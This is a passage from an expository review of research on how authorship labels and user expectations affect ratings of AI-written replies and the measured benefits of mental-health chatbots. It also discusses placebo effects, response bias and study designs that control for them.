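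Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, applied the crossed design to medical questions. They used 65 questions from a Reddit forum where physicians answer the public, each with a physician's reply and a ChatGPT reply. The analysis covered 1,454 people, who each read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient and rated the reply from 1 to 5.

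| Average rating | ChatGPT's text, "physician" label | ChatGPT's text, "chatbot" label | Physician's text, "physician" label | Physician's text, "chatbot" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 3.65 | 3.30 | 2.58 | 2.33 |
| Quality | 4.19 | 3.94 | 3.22 | 3.10 |
| Trust | 3.94 | 3.58 | 3.12 | 2.76 |
| Would like such a reply from a doctor | 3.86 | 3.45 | 2.79 | 2.60 |

ChatGPT's text scored highest on every measure when people believed that a physician had written it. For empathy, *T* is about 1.02 points and *L* about 0.30, so ChatGPT leads by 0.72 points when the labels are true. The "physician" label added 0.35 points to ChatGPT's text and 0.25 to the physicians' text. This difference was not significant, and Ruben and colleagues conclude that the effects of text and label do not interact. However, a modest interaction is still possible, because a rough calculation from their published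 figures shows that the label could add as much as 0.4 points more to ChatGPT's text than to the physicians'.

These two effect sizes are not comparable with the *d* of 0.27 for medical advice, because the analysis appears to compare averages for each question. Such averages vary much less than individual people's ratings, which makes any effect look larger relative to the variation. The usual conventions, which would class both effects as large, are therefore misleading here.

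The sample has a more serious problem. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and excluded anyone who failed an attention question, could not name the stated author or summarised the patient's question wrongly. This left 978 people with the "physician" label and only 476 with the "chatbot" label. If the groups started out equal, the checks removed about 62% of the people told "chatbot" and 21% of those told "physician". After these exclusions, random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike, and people who remembered the word "chatbot" may be those who cared most about it.

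The size of *T* is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, the average empathy rating is 3.25 for ChatGPT's replies and 2.60 for the physicians', which cannot be averages of the figures in the table. The difference between them would make *T* 0.65, still about twice the effect of the label.

Research assistants who did not know who had written each reply found that ChatGPT's replies acknowledged patients' feelings more often than the physicians' (*d* = 0.79) and seemed much less rushed (*d* = 1.82), which may explain why they did so well. The physicians were answering strangers on Reddit in their spare time, so they may well write more warmly to their own patients.

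### Telling raters the source

Ovsyannikova and colleagues tested how much of the AI's lead remains when people are told who wrote each reply. Participants read descriptions of good and bad experiences, each with one human reply and one from GPT-4. They rated both replies for compassion on a five-point scale and picked the better one. Some participants saw accurate authorship labels, and others saw no labels. In one experiment the human replies came from the best of ten online writers, and in another from trained volunteers on a crisis line.

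| | No labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| AI's lead in compassion over selected writers | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| AI's lead in compassion over crisis-line volunteers | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Choices for AI over selected writers | 68% | 57% |
| Choices for AI over crisis-line volunteers | 74% | 62% |

Disclosure removed a little more than half of the AI's lead in compassion, but people still preferred its replies. Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025), in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content*, also found that participants in a field experiment tended to prefer the AI's answers to popular questions, and that this preference shrank significantly among the half who knew where each answer came from.

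People who choose between a human's reply and an AI's before reading either tend to choose the human's. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four experiments. In the first three, participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died, then drew a reply from one of two decks, accurately marked "HUMAN" and "AI". In the fourth, they described their own experiences and received replies written for them. Participants chose the human source 57% to 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and felt more heard by them.

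The choice and the rating measure different things, which helps explain what Wenger and colleagues call a paradox. Participants choose a deck before seeing the reply, so they must rely largely on the label, but they rate a reply after reading it. In the notation above, the choice mostly reflects *L* and the rating reflects *T* − *L*. This explanation is incomplete because participants in the first three experiments chose 16 or 20 times and could have learned from earlier replies that the AI's were better. They may also want a person to care, even if that person writes less well.

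The ratings are weaker evidence than the choices because participants rated only the replies they had chosen. If they chose the AI for problems they thought suited it, its replies had an advantage. The AI's lead also depended on who wrote the human replies. It was 0.83 points out of seven in the second experiment, where undergraduate assistants wrote them, and only 0.18 in the third, which used carefully selected writers and crisis-line volunteers.

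### Where labels did little

Labels have weaker effects outside medicine and emotional support. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed an article about universal basic income to a random sample of 3,861 British adults, whereas most of this research uses volunteer panels. About half of the participants saw a statement at the end of the article that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy or concern about online misinformation, perhaps because people's views on these are more settled than their opinion of an article they have just read.

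The published estimates imply that the label lowered the article's score by about 0.08 points among participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, and by about 0.24 among the rest. Wang and colleagues infer that the penalty is partly due to unfamiliarity with the technology. They collected their data in mid-2024, when about half of those they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so the penalty may have shrunk since.

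In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) studied 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Participants did not take the label to mean "false", but they assumed that AI had written the headlines without human help.

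*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) tested the effect of labels on fiction, which gives readers no facts to doubt. Each of 254 people read one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attributed to a human writer, to Claude or to nobody. On a seven-point scale that combined creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, the average was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. None of the differences was significant. But the difference between the human and AI labels had a *d* of about 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.17 to 0.45, so the study could easily have missed a penalty as large as the one for medical advice.

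The average may also hide opposite reactions. Participants with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story if it had the AI label, while enthusiasts showed no such difference. The label also strongly affected estimates of how long the story had taken to write, which were typically 148 minutes with the human label and 6 minutes with the AI label. People who guessed longer times enjoyed the story more, although enjoying a story could also make people think it took more work.

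*AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) reports another null result. It also describes an earlier email study in which readers trusted a message less the more AI involvement they were told about. In the medical experiments, by contrast, partial AI involvement lowered ratings as much as full AI authorship.

### When human and machine texts are mixed

Such differences may depend on whether readers think they are looking at a mixture of human and AI writing. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, asked people to rate the trustworthiness of Airbnb hosts from 0 to 100 based on short profiles, all written by humans. In the first experiment, which had 389 participants after exclusions, some people believed that the hosts had written all ten profiles, and others believed that an AI had written them all. The average rating was 66.64 in both groups.

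In a later experiment with 208 people, the researchers told most participants that some profiles came from an AI and some from the hosts. Each participant rated five profiles that people in an earlier test had tended to take for AI writing and five that had seemed human.

| What participants believed or did | Trust in AI-like profiles minus trust in human-like profiles |
|---|---|
| Believed hosts wrote everything | +1.8 |
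| Believed the set was mixed, saw no labels | −1.3 |
| Believed the set was mixed, saw labels | −2.5 |
| Believed the set was mixed, guessed each author first | −3.2 |

When the profiles were labeled, the AI-like ones lost about 4.4 points relative to the human-like ones, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people have no reason to consider the source when it is always the same, but use it as a clue when it varies.

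Another explanation is that people rate profiles relative to one another. Suppose a reader trusts every AI-written profile ten points less than a human one. In a set of only AI profiles, the reader may still give the best ones 80 and the worst ones 50, so the distrust doesn't show up in the ratings. If so, the identical averages show only that people used the scale in the same way, not that they trusted the AI profiles as much as the human ones.

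The evidence for the mixed-set condition is limited because no single experiment randomly assigned people to either uniform or mixed sets of AI-labelled profiles. The comparison relies on separate experiments that used different profiles. The "AI" label also went only to profiles that already looked like AI writing, which may have made it especially believable.

A label can lower ratings even when participants don't see a mixture of labels. In the medical experiments, each participant saw the same label on all four answers, and the "AI" label still lowered ratings. Participants may have compared the AI with the physician they would normally consult. It probably also matters that an Airbnb host is a person regardless of who writes the profile, whereas replacing a physician with an AI changes who gives the advice.

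In a mixed set, AI-like profiles lost about three points even without labels, because readers guessed which ones an AI had written. This drop was significant only in an analysis that allowed for some people being more trusting than others. Raters who know that some replies come from an AI are therefore not fully blind, even without labels, if the AI has a recognisable style.

### Whether patients find AI more empathetic

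The Reddit questions used by Ruben and colleagues came from a 2023 comparison by Ayers and colleagues, which did much to suggest that chatbots are more empathetic than doctors. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* that the raters preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of evaluations, and that its replies were much longer. The raters were health professionals, not patients, and did not know who had written the replies. Han and colleagues also describe a review that pooled 13 studies and found that the results favoured AI on perceived empathy. Most of these studies used written text, and many used stand-ins for patients.

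A claim that patients find AI more empathetic therefore depends on what the raters knew. If they did not know the source, the result estimates *T*, the advantage of the AI's text. A hospital that tells patients when AI has written to them should expect something closer to *T* − *L*, the advantage that remains after disclosure. In the data from Ruben and colleagues, disclosure would reduce the AI's lead in empathy from 1.02 points to 0.72. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, it eliminated the AI's lead in making people feel heard. Having a physician check the AI's drafts may make them safer, but Reis and colleagues found that mentioning the physician did not make the answers seem more empathetic or reliable than naming the AI alone.

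## Whether expectations change outcomes or only reports

Someone who expects a chatbot to help may report feeling less depressed after using it for a month. They may be less depressed, or they may feel much the same and have given a more cheerful answer out of politeness or because they think a month's effort ought to have achieved something. The second explanation is response bias, a systematic tendency to answer in a particular direction regardless of one's actual state. Demand characteristics are one cause, but people may also want to believe in their own progress even when no researcher has hinted at the expected result.

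When a treated group reports more improvement than an untreated one,

reported difference = difference in actual improvement + difference in response bias

A questionnaire score combines any real change with response bias. To separate the two, researchers need an outcome that response bias can hardly affect, such as a blood test or a hospital admission. A blinded observer offers only limited protection, because a psychiatrist who scores a patient's depression relies mostly on what the patient says. Performance tests fall somewhere in between, because participants who want to please the researcher can't simply report a better result, but they can try harder.

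There is no blood test for pain, so some researchers use signal detection analysis. They apply two touches of known strength, one hot and one merely warm, and record how often people call each "painful". The measure of how well people tell the touches apart is *d*′ (unrelated to Cohen's *d*):

*d*′ = *z*(share who call the hot touch painful) − *z*(share who call the warm touch painful)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The figures below are invented.

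| | Hot touch "painful" | Warm touch "painful" | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the placebo | 84% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Afterwards, if people only became more reluctant to say "painful" | 50% | 16% | 1.0 |
| Afterwards, if people felt differences in heat less sharply | 50% | 31% | 0.5 |

Reports of pain fall in both cases, but *d*′ falls only in the second. However, *d*′ would also stay at 1.0 if a placebo made both touches hurt less by the same amount, so an unchanged *d*′ does not prove that the experience stayed the same.

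### Which symptoms respond to a placebo

The broadest clinical evidence comes from *Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions* (Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2010), a review for Cochrane, which publishes summaries of medical evidence. They analysed 202 trials that randomly assigned patients to a placebo or to no treatment. In 158 of these, with 10,525 patients, the outcome was a score on a scale. The effects below are differences between the two groups, measured in standard deviations, and positive values favour the placebo.

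| Outcome | Effect of placebo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.23 | 0.17 to 0.28 |
| Reported by patients | 0.26 | 0.19 to 0.32 |
| Reported by observers | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Pain | 0.28 | 0.19 to 0.36 |
| Nausea | 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.46 |

Placebos had no statistically significant effect on depression, anxiety, insomnia, high blood pressure, obesity, smoking or dementia, although the confidence intervals were wide.

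Patients reported twice as much benefit as observers did, which Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche attribute to response bias. But the difference of 0.13 is uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.26, and the two sets of trials did not cover the same illnesses. In a further 44 trials, which recorded only whether patients improved, the effect was the same whoever reported it. None of these trials could blind patients to whether they were getting any treatment, which might exaggerate the effect of placebos but can also hide it. In 13 acupuncture trials, for example, untreated patients took more painkillers than those who received sham acupuncture, which could have made the sham treatment look less effective.

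Other researchers reanalysed earlier versions of the review. Wampold and colleagues got similar numbers but interpreted them differently. Vase and colleagues found that placebos did little for pain in ordinary trials but a great deal in experiments designed to study how placebos work. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche thought errors of method had exaggerated this contrast, but their own updated data also show a larger effect in trials designed to study placebos (0.34) than in the rest (0.20). They also accept that response bias is unlikely to explain all of the pain relief, since laboratory studies have linked this relief to endorphins, the body's own painkillers.

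Patients' beliefs about their treatment may explain part of the variation. In four acupuncture trials, sham needling reduced pain by 16 points on a 100-point scale, about three-quarters of what anti-inflammatory drugs achieve in arthritis. In three other pain trials of good quality, placebos reduced it by only 3 points, and specialists regard 10 as the smallest reduction that matters. The acupuncture researchers had told patients that they would receive one of two real treatments or none, and had not mentioned a placebo. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche noticed this only after seeing the results, and the pattern disappears without those four trials, so it is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, users of mental health chatbots resemble the acupuncture patients, because nobody tells them that their chatbot might be a placebo.

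### Test scores after a promise of improvement

A 2016 experiment by Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues at George Mason University attracted much attention because it used intelligence tests, on which response bias cannot directly raise a score. They studied brain training, exercises that are supposed to improve thinking in general. According to Cosmos' *Is brain training a sham?*, one recruitment flyer advertised "brain training and cognitive enhancement" and cited studies in which training had increased fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The other flyer offered course credit and did not mention the purpose. Everyone did the same hour of training and took intelligence tests before it and the next day. People who answered the first flyer gained the equivalent of five to ten IQ points, while the others did not improve.

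An hour of exercises is very unlikely to make anyone that much cleverer, so the promise seems to have caused the gain. But MindBlog's *Placebo effects in brain training* (2016) notes that participants selected themselves into the two groups by choosing which flyer to answer, although the staff who tested them did not know which one they had chosen. People who respond to an offer of cognitive enhancement may be more ambitious than people who want course credit. They may also be more likely to believe that intelligence can change, but a later experiment, *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects in Working Memory Training*, concluded that this belief was not responsible for the effect. Ambition and effort remain possible explanations. Someone who came to get smarter has a reason to concentrate harder on the second test, which would raise the score without any change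 in ability.

In *Expectation effects in working memory training* (2022), Parong, Seitz and colleagues assigned expectations at random. About 125 people trained over several sessions, either on a demanding memory task or on trivia questions. Half of each training group received information and experiences designed to convince them that training helps, and the other half received ones designed to convince them that it doesn't. The discouraged group was neutral rather than pessimistic afterward (4.07 on a seven-point scale, against 5.24 for the encouraged group). After training, the encouraged group did better on ten cognitive tests taken together.

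The statistical evidence for this is weak. The team halved the *p*-value, from about 0.09 to the published 0.044, because they had predicted the direction of the effect. That is hard to justify for a test that combines ten scores and can reach significance whichever way they differ. The researchers then revealed the deception and tested everyone again. The effect of expectation was no longer significant, while the effect of the memory training was. This is roughly what would happen if encouragement had increased people's effort and not their ability, although a small effect of expectation could have remained undetected.

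Studies of attention point towards no effect. In 2019 Tiraboschi and colleagues reported that people who had read about the benefits of video games improved at spotting targets across a wide field of view after a short session of Sudoku. Joessel and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with more people and better blinding, and found that neither positive nor negative expectations made a difference. Gonçalves, Tiraboschi and colleagues ran another version in *No Effect of Expectancy on Visuospatial Attention* (2026). Participants watched either an encouraging or a neutral video and then shot zombies in virtual reality for ten minutes. Among the 77 who had also taken the attention test beforehand, the encouraging video raised expectations but not scores. Among the other 63, the video did not raise expectations, so their scores don't test whether expectations affect attention. Samples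 of this size could miss a small effect, such as the gain of about 1% that Kloft and colleagues reported with a sham AI, but the results make it unlikely that a brief promise regularly produces gains as large as Foroughi's.

The measured benefit of brain training can also depend on the control group. *Comparison of Cognitive Change after Working Memory Training and Logic and Planning Training in Healthy Older Adults* describes a reanalysis of trials in younger adults. Memory training appeared to raise intelligence in trials where the control group did nothing, but there was no support for a benefit in trials where the control group did another activity.

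### What a waiting list leaves in

When people hear that a chatbot relieves depression, the evidence is usually a trial whose control group did nothing. The best-known is the 2025 trial of Therabot, a psychotherapy chatbot that a team at Dartmouth College built. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues describe the trial in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. They advertised on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned them to use Therabot or join a waiting list. Users received daily prompts for four weeks and kept access for another four. They sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours with the chatbot.

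Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported that depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% after eight weeks. That figure is the change from users' own starting point, so it includes natural recovery and regression to the mean. On the PHQ-9, a 27-point depression questionnaire, users of the chatbot, Therabot, improved by 7.9 points and people on the waiting list by 4.2. The Therabot group's advantage was 3.7 points, a little under half of its total improvement. The trial still estimated this advantage as large, at about 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations.

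The waiting list removes natural recovery from the result, but not expectancy:

advantage over a waiting list = effect of the therapy itself + effect of attention and routine + placebo effect + difference in response bias

People on the waiting list may also have put off other attempts to feel better because help was on its way. The main outcomes, as listed by The Mental Elf, a blog about mental health research, were all measured with self-report questionnaires. Users also rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as outpatients rate their bond with a therapist, but that too is a self-report. Therabot may still work, but nobody can tell from this trial how much of the 3.7 points would remain if the waiting group had received something equally promising. The Dartmouth summary of the trial calls for an active control in future research.

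A digital placebo is a program that resembles the treatment but has its active part removed or weakened. It might replace therapy exercises with general health information, or lock most of an app and leave only a questionnaire and a short video. *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms* (Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2026) pooled 30 trials of digital treatments with 5,680 participants. Depression scores in the placebo groups improved by 0.44 standard deviations from start to end, and by 0.69 among people with a psychiatric diagnosis. An earlier review by the same team, *Magnitude of the Digital Placebo Effect and Its Moderators on Generalized Anxiety Symptoms* (2025), found an improvement of 0.28 standard deviations for anxiety.

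In Benedetti's terms, these numbers are placebo responses, not placebo effects. The trials had no untreated groups, so the numbers do not isolate the effect of expectation. The depression data also provide weak evidence that expectation was not the main cause. Participants improved by 0.47 in the nine trials where they were not blinded, and by 0.35 in the twelve trials where only they were blinded and could more easily believe they had the real treatment. A strong expectancy effect should have produced the opposite pattern. The evidence is weak because the intervals overlap widely and the trials differ in other ways.

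### Chatbots against other chatbots

A sham chatbot is hard to build, as a later section explains, so some researchers use an ordinary chatbot as the control. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to three groups. The first used a chatbot designed for solution-focused therapy, which concentrates on a person's goals and strengths. The second used ChatGPT, and the third only filled in the study's questionnaires.

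The table compares their results with those of other trials. Positive values mean the chatbot in the first column did better than the control. The results for Woebot, an early chatbot that taught students cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) techniques for two weeks, come from *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. The last row comes from *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression symptoms* (2026), which pooled ten trials.

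| Chatbot | Control group | Effect on depression (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| ChatGPT | Questionnaires only | 0.44 |
| Woebot | Written information | 0.44 |
| Solution-focused chatbot | ChatGPT | 0.03 (not significant) |
| CBT chatbots, ten trials | Various | 0.40 |

Better controls may not explain why the benefit shrinks down the column, because Therabot's users had more serious problems than Woebot's students, and the trials also differ in length and in the quality of the chatbots. Only the two results from Kuta and colleagues compare different controls within one trial. In that trial, people with ChatGPT ended up less depressed than people who only filled in questionnaires, and people with the specialised chatbot did almost no better than those with ChatGPT.

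This result does not show that chatbots help only through expectation, because ChatGPT may itself relieve depression, for example by suggesting a walk, questioning a gloomy thought or helping somebody plan a difficult conversation. Any effect the two chatbots share could come from useful conversation, expectancy, response bias or some of each. The trial was also small. With about 60 people assigned to each group, it could not rule out that the specialised chatbot was better or worse than ChatGPT by a third of a standard deviation.

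The anxiety results give some reason to doubt that response bias explains all of the reported improvement. In the pooled analysis of CBT chatbots, the effect on anxiety was only 0.03 (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.15), and Woebot's users did not differ from their control group on anxiety. People who exaggerate their progress to please a researcher would presumably do so on the anxiety questionnaire too. This argument is not conclusive, because people might expect a chatbot to lift their mood but not to calm them, and Therabot's users did report less anxiety.

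Larger reviews don't resolve the matter, because they tend to combine trials with different kinds of control group. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 32 trials with an average effect on depression of 0.29. The control group was passive in 13 of the trials, had an active alternative in nine and received information in eight, so the average does not estimate the effect against any one kind of control. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress and Promoting Health Behaviors Among Adolescents and Young Adults* (2025) reports an average effect on depression of 0.43, also with various controls. Its estimate for generative chatbots, the kind people mostly use now, was too uncertain to reach significance.

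### Confiding in a partner who may be a machine

Loneliness is a harder case than depression because it consists of how a person feels about their relationships. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* draws on a model in which closeness develops when someone reveals something personal and perceives the reply as understanding, validating and caring. If that model is right, a user's beliefs about their conversation partner are part of how closeness develops. That would fit Rubin and colleagues' finding that people rated supportive replies lower when told they came from an AI.

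An earlier experiment by Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner, published in 2018, found no such difference. Ho describes it in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*. Participants talked online about either a personal concern and their feelings about it or their schedule for the day. Some believed their partner was a chatbot and others believed it was a person, but every partner was a person because chatbots at the time could not respond well enough. People who talked about their feelings felt better, more optimistic and better understood than people who talked about their schedules, and the benefit was the same whichever partner they believed they had. They also disclosed just as much to the supposed chatbot.

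This is evidence that a good conversation can help even when people think the listener is a machine, but it is weaker evidence that beliefs make no difference. The study had 98 participants, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*, or about 25 in each of the four combinations. The researchers had a good chance of detecting an effect of belief among those who discussed their feelings only if it was about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Participants also rated the benefits themselves, immediately afterward, so response bias could have affected both groups equally. And the experiment varied what people believed their partner was, not whether they expected the conversation to help. People in both groups could have expected it to, since most people probably think that talking about a problem does some good.

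Later results are mixed. Ho writes that her group's newer work did find differences, depending on the type of conversation and how the partner responded. In *Digital Confessions*, an experiment with 286 people, those who talked to a chatbot described their disclosures as no less intimate than those who talked to a human did. But in *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, participants each talked to two chatbots, believing that one was a person, and disclosed more to that one. One of the researchers told PsyPost that the effects "aren't dramatic in magnitude" (*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*). None of these experiments shows whether a change in disclosure leads to a lasting change in loneliness.

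### When a benefit from expectation counts

The source of an improvement may not matter much to the user. If a lonely person feels less lonely because they expected help, the relief is real and worth having. With response bias, the person reports feeling less lonely but is as lonely as before. Researchers cannot distinguish these two cases from questionnaires alone.

Real relief from a placebo may still fade with the novelty, keep someone from a treatment that would have helped more, or depend on a false belief. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche argue that doctors should prescribe a placebo only if they tell the patient what it is and trials have shown that it works when disclosed. None of the trials in their review had tested a fully disclosed placebo. In brain training, *Open-Label Placebo Cognitive Training May Be Ineffective for Cognitive Improvement* (2020) reports a large randomised trial in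 which participants knew that their training was a placebo. The training improved neither their test scores nor their own assessments. Overselling a chatbot could therefore give users a real benefit that honesty would remove, but that benefit is a poor reason to oversell it.

A claim about the system needs a stricter standard, because an expectation effect depends on a product's reputation, and any other product with the same reputation would produce it. Suppose that a chatbot beats a waiting list by four points and that an equally convincing sham beats the list by three. People offered the chatbot did report feeling better than people who had to wait, but only the one-point difference between the chatbot and the sham supports the claim that the chatbot's therapy relieves depression. Users of the solution-focused chatbot in the trial by Kuta and colleagues may well have benefited, but the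 trial gives no good reason to credit the therapeutic design, since people who opened ChatGPT did about as well.

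## When expectations bias a comparison, and the designs that prevent it

Most evaluations compare things, such as two chatbots, or a chatbot and a waiting list. Users' expectations bias a comparison only if they differ between the things compared or affect the results for each differently. If users expect the same of two chatbots, and this raises both ratings by half a point, the difference between the ratings doesn't change.

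A simple equation covers both cases:

rating = quality + weight × expectation + error

Quality is the average rating a system would get from people with neutral expectations, and expectation is how far a person's belief lies above or below neutral. The weight is the number of points by which the rating rises for each point of expectation. The error covers taste, mood and everything else that averages out over many people. The average ratings of chatbots A and B therefore differ by

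(quality of A − quality of B) + (weight for A × expectation of A − weight for B × expectation of B)

and the second bracket is the bias.

Suppose chatbot A deserves 5.0 out of 7 and chatbot B deserves 4.6. Suppose also that calling a chatbot "new" raises expectations by one point and calling it "old" lowers them by the same amount.

| Situation | Rating of A | Rating of B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
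| Both called new, weight 0.4 for both | 5.4 | 5.0 | 0.4 (correct) |
| A called old and B called new, weight 0.4 for both | 4.6 | 5.0 | −0.4 |
| Both called new, weight 0.1 for A and 0.7 for B | 5.1 | 5.3 | −0.2 |
| Both called new, weight 0.4 for A and −0.4 for B | 5.4 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

When only B is called new, the ranking reverses because the bias of 0.8 points is larger than A's true lead. A larger sample makes this false result more convincing. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 and 20 people rate each chatbot, the standard error of the difference is 0.38, and researchers would probably dismiss B's lead as noise. With 2,000 people per chatbot, the standard error falls to 0.04, and B's lead looks conclusive.

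The weights can differ because, as in the Bayesian model described earlier, a description affects ratings more when quality is harder to judge. If legal chatbot A links to its sources and legal chatbot B does not, the same flattering description helps B more. A weight can be negative if a system disappoints people. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment in which players saw good, neutral or bad ratings of a game before playing it. Good ratings raised players' own ratings of a game that lived up to them, but lowered their ratings of an unenjoyable one. Praising two systems equally can therefore exaggerate the gap between them.

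The equation makes the simplifying assumption that expectation adds the same amount whatever the quality. In the Bayesian model, people instead take a weighted average of their expectation and their impression, so equal expectations leave the ranking intact but shrink the gap. If the expectation has a weight of 0.4, A's true lead of 0.4 points would appear as 0.24 points.

Whether a difference in expectations counts as bias depends on the question. A company that wants to know whether its new model is better than its old one should hide the models' names, but it should leave the name on if it wants to know how customers will like a product under its real name.

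### Judging differently and talking differently

A description can affect ratings by changing how people judge the same conversation or by changing the conversation itself, as in the feedback loop described earlier. The second effect also occurs with systems that do not use language. Kosch and colleagues describe a version of Tetris that adjusted the speed of the falling pieces to the player's performance and eye movements. The researchers told only some of the players about the adjustment, and the two groups then played at different speeds.

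Researchers can separate the two effects by showing the transcripts to readers who do not know what the users were told. Suppose that users who heard "caring" rate a chatbot 0.6 points higher than users who heard "mechanical". Blind readers rate the first group's conversations 0.2 points higher than the second group's. The readers never heard the descriptions, so their gap must come from the conversations, and about 0.4 points remain for judgement:

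total effect (0.6) = effect through the conversation (0.2) + effect on judgement (0.4)

This subtraction works only if readers are as sensitive to differences between conversations as users are. If readers notice only half of the difference that users felt, the conversation accounts for 0.4 points and judgement for 0.2. Researchers can test this by including a clearly better and a clearly worse model and checking whether users and readers rate them equally far apart.

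The transcript must also contain whatever mattered to the user, and it probably doesn't when the reply is about the user's own bereavement. It also must not reveal the description the user was given. If the user writes "they told me you care about people," the reader is no longer blinded.

Finally, the description must affect judgements of both kinds of conversation equally, or the split will depend on which conversations the researchers use. To check this, they can randomly label the transcripts "caring" or "mechanical" for a second group of readers. Any difference between judgements of the same text under the two labels is then an effect of the label on judgement, at least among readers.

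The estimate for judgement is also less precise than either of the gaps it comes from. If each gap has a standard error of 0.1, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.14, so with an estimate of 0.4 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7.

The two effects need different remedies. Having blind readers judge the conversations removes the effect of expectations on judgement, but not their effect on the conversation itself, because that effect is already in the text they read. To remove it too, researchers have to control what users believe while they are typing.

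### Hiding names and choosing neutral words

The main designs differ in what they remove.

| Design | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hide which system is which | Expectations tied to a name, maker or price | Guesses based on style or speed |
| Describe all systems in the same neutral words | Differences created by the researchers' wording | What people already believe about each system |
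| Compare the real system with a sham | Most of the effect of believing that one has AI support | Differences that arise if people see through the sham |
| Use an active control with matched expectations | Differences in expected benefit, for the outcomes matched | Expectations that change later, and any real help the control gives |
| Cross what people get with what they are told | Confusion between the system's effect and the description's | Disbelief, and the need to deceive people |
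| Measure expectations before and after use | Nothing, but it can expose a mismatch | The bias itself |

Hiding systems' names is simple when people compare short texts. It is harder when they use a whole product, because the interface reveals who made it. The next best choice is to describe the systems neutrally, but researchers can easily bias a description without saying anything false. In an experiment that Kosch and colleagues describe, participants used a single robot interface, which the researchers presented as having either many features or few. People preferred the robot when it was described as having more features. A research team that explains the new system's features carefully and introduces the old one as "the baseline" may bias participants toward the new system in the same way.

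Neutral wording cannot prevent bias if the system itself looks new. Kosch and colleagues cite a comparison of two touch devices in which much of the difference in attractiveness and pleasure seemed to come from how new each device looked.

Medicine has a way to hide a change from people without lying to them. *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* (Enck, Klosterhalfen and Zipfel, 2011) describes hidden treatment, in which patients know that they will receive a drug but not when. Relief after the hidden dose cannot come from knowing that it was given. Some drugs that doctors commonly believed to relieve pain had no effect when given this way.

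A developer could do something similar by telling volunteers that their chatbot will switch to another model sometime during the month, then choosing the day at random for each person. If satisfaction rises after the switch, the announcement cannot be the cause. Users may still notice a change of style and draw their own conclusions, so the method works better for small updates than for a new product.

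### Sham systems and what they are compared with

Kosch and colleagues distinguish placebo studies from placebo-controlled studies. A placebo study compares a sham with nothing, or with the ordinary version of a task, to show what effect belief alone can have. Most of the sham-AI experiments described earlier are placebo studies. To show what effect a real system has beyond that of belief, a placebo-controlled study compares it with a sham, as in one comparison of a working brain–computer interface with one that did nothing.

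Placebo studies and placebo-controlled studies are easy to confuse, but they test different things. When a sham AI improves ratings in a placebo study, that does not show that real AI systems are useless. If a real system only ties with the sham in a placebo-controlled study, researchers cannot tell whether both helped or neither did unless they add a third group with no system, like the untreated patients in the back-pain example.

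A sham is easiest to build for something the user cannot observe directly, such as an algorithm that supposedly adjusts the difficulty of a puzzle. A sham chatbot is harder to build because it has to reply to the user. People will notice irrelevant replies within a minute or two and expect less, but relevant and sympathetic replies may help them. Researchers who test psychotherapy have the same difficulty, because any convincing imitation of therapy includes attention and a good relationship with the therapist, which may be part of what makes therapy work.

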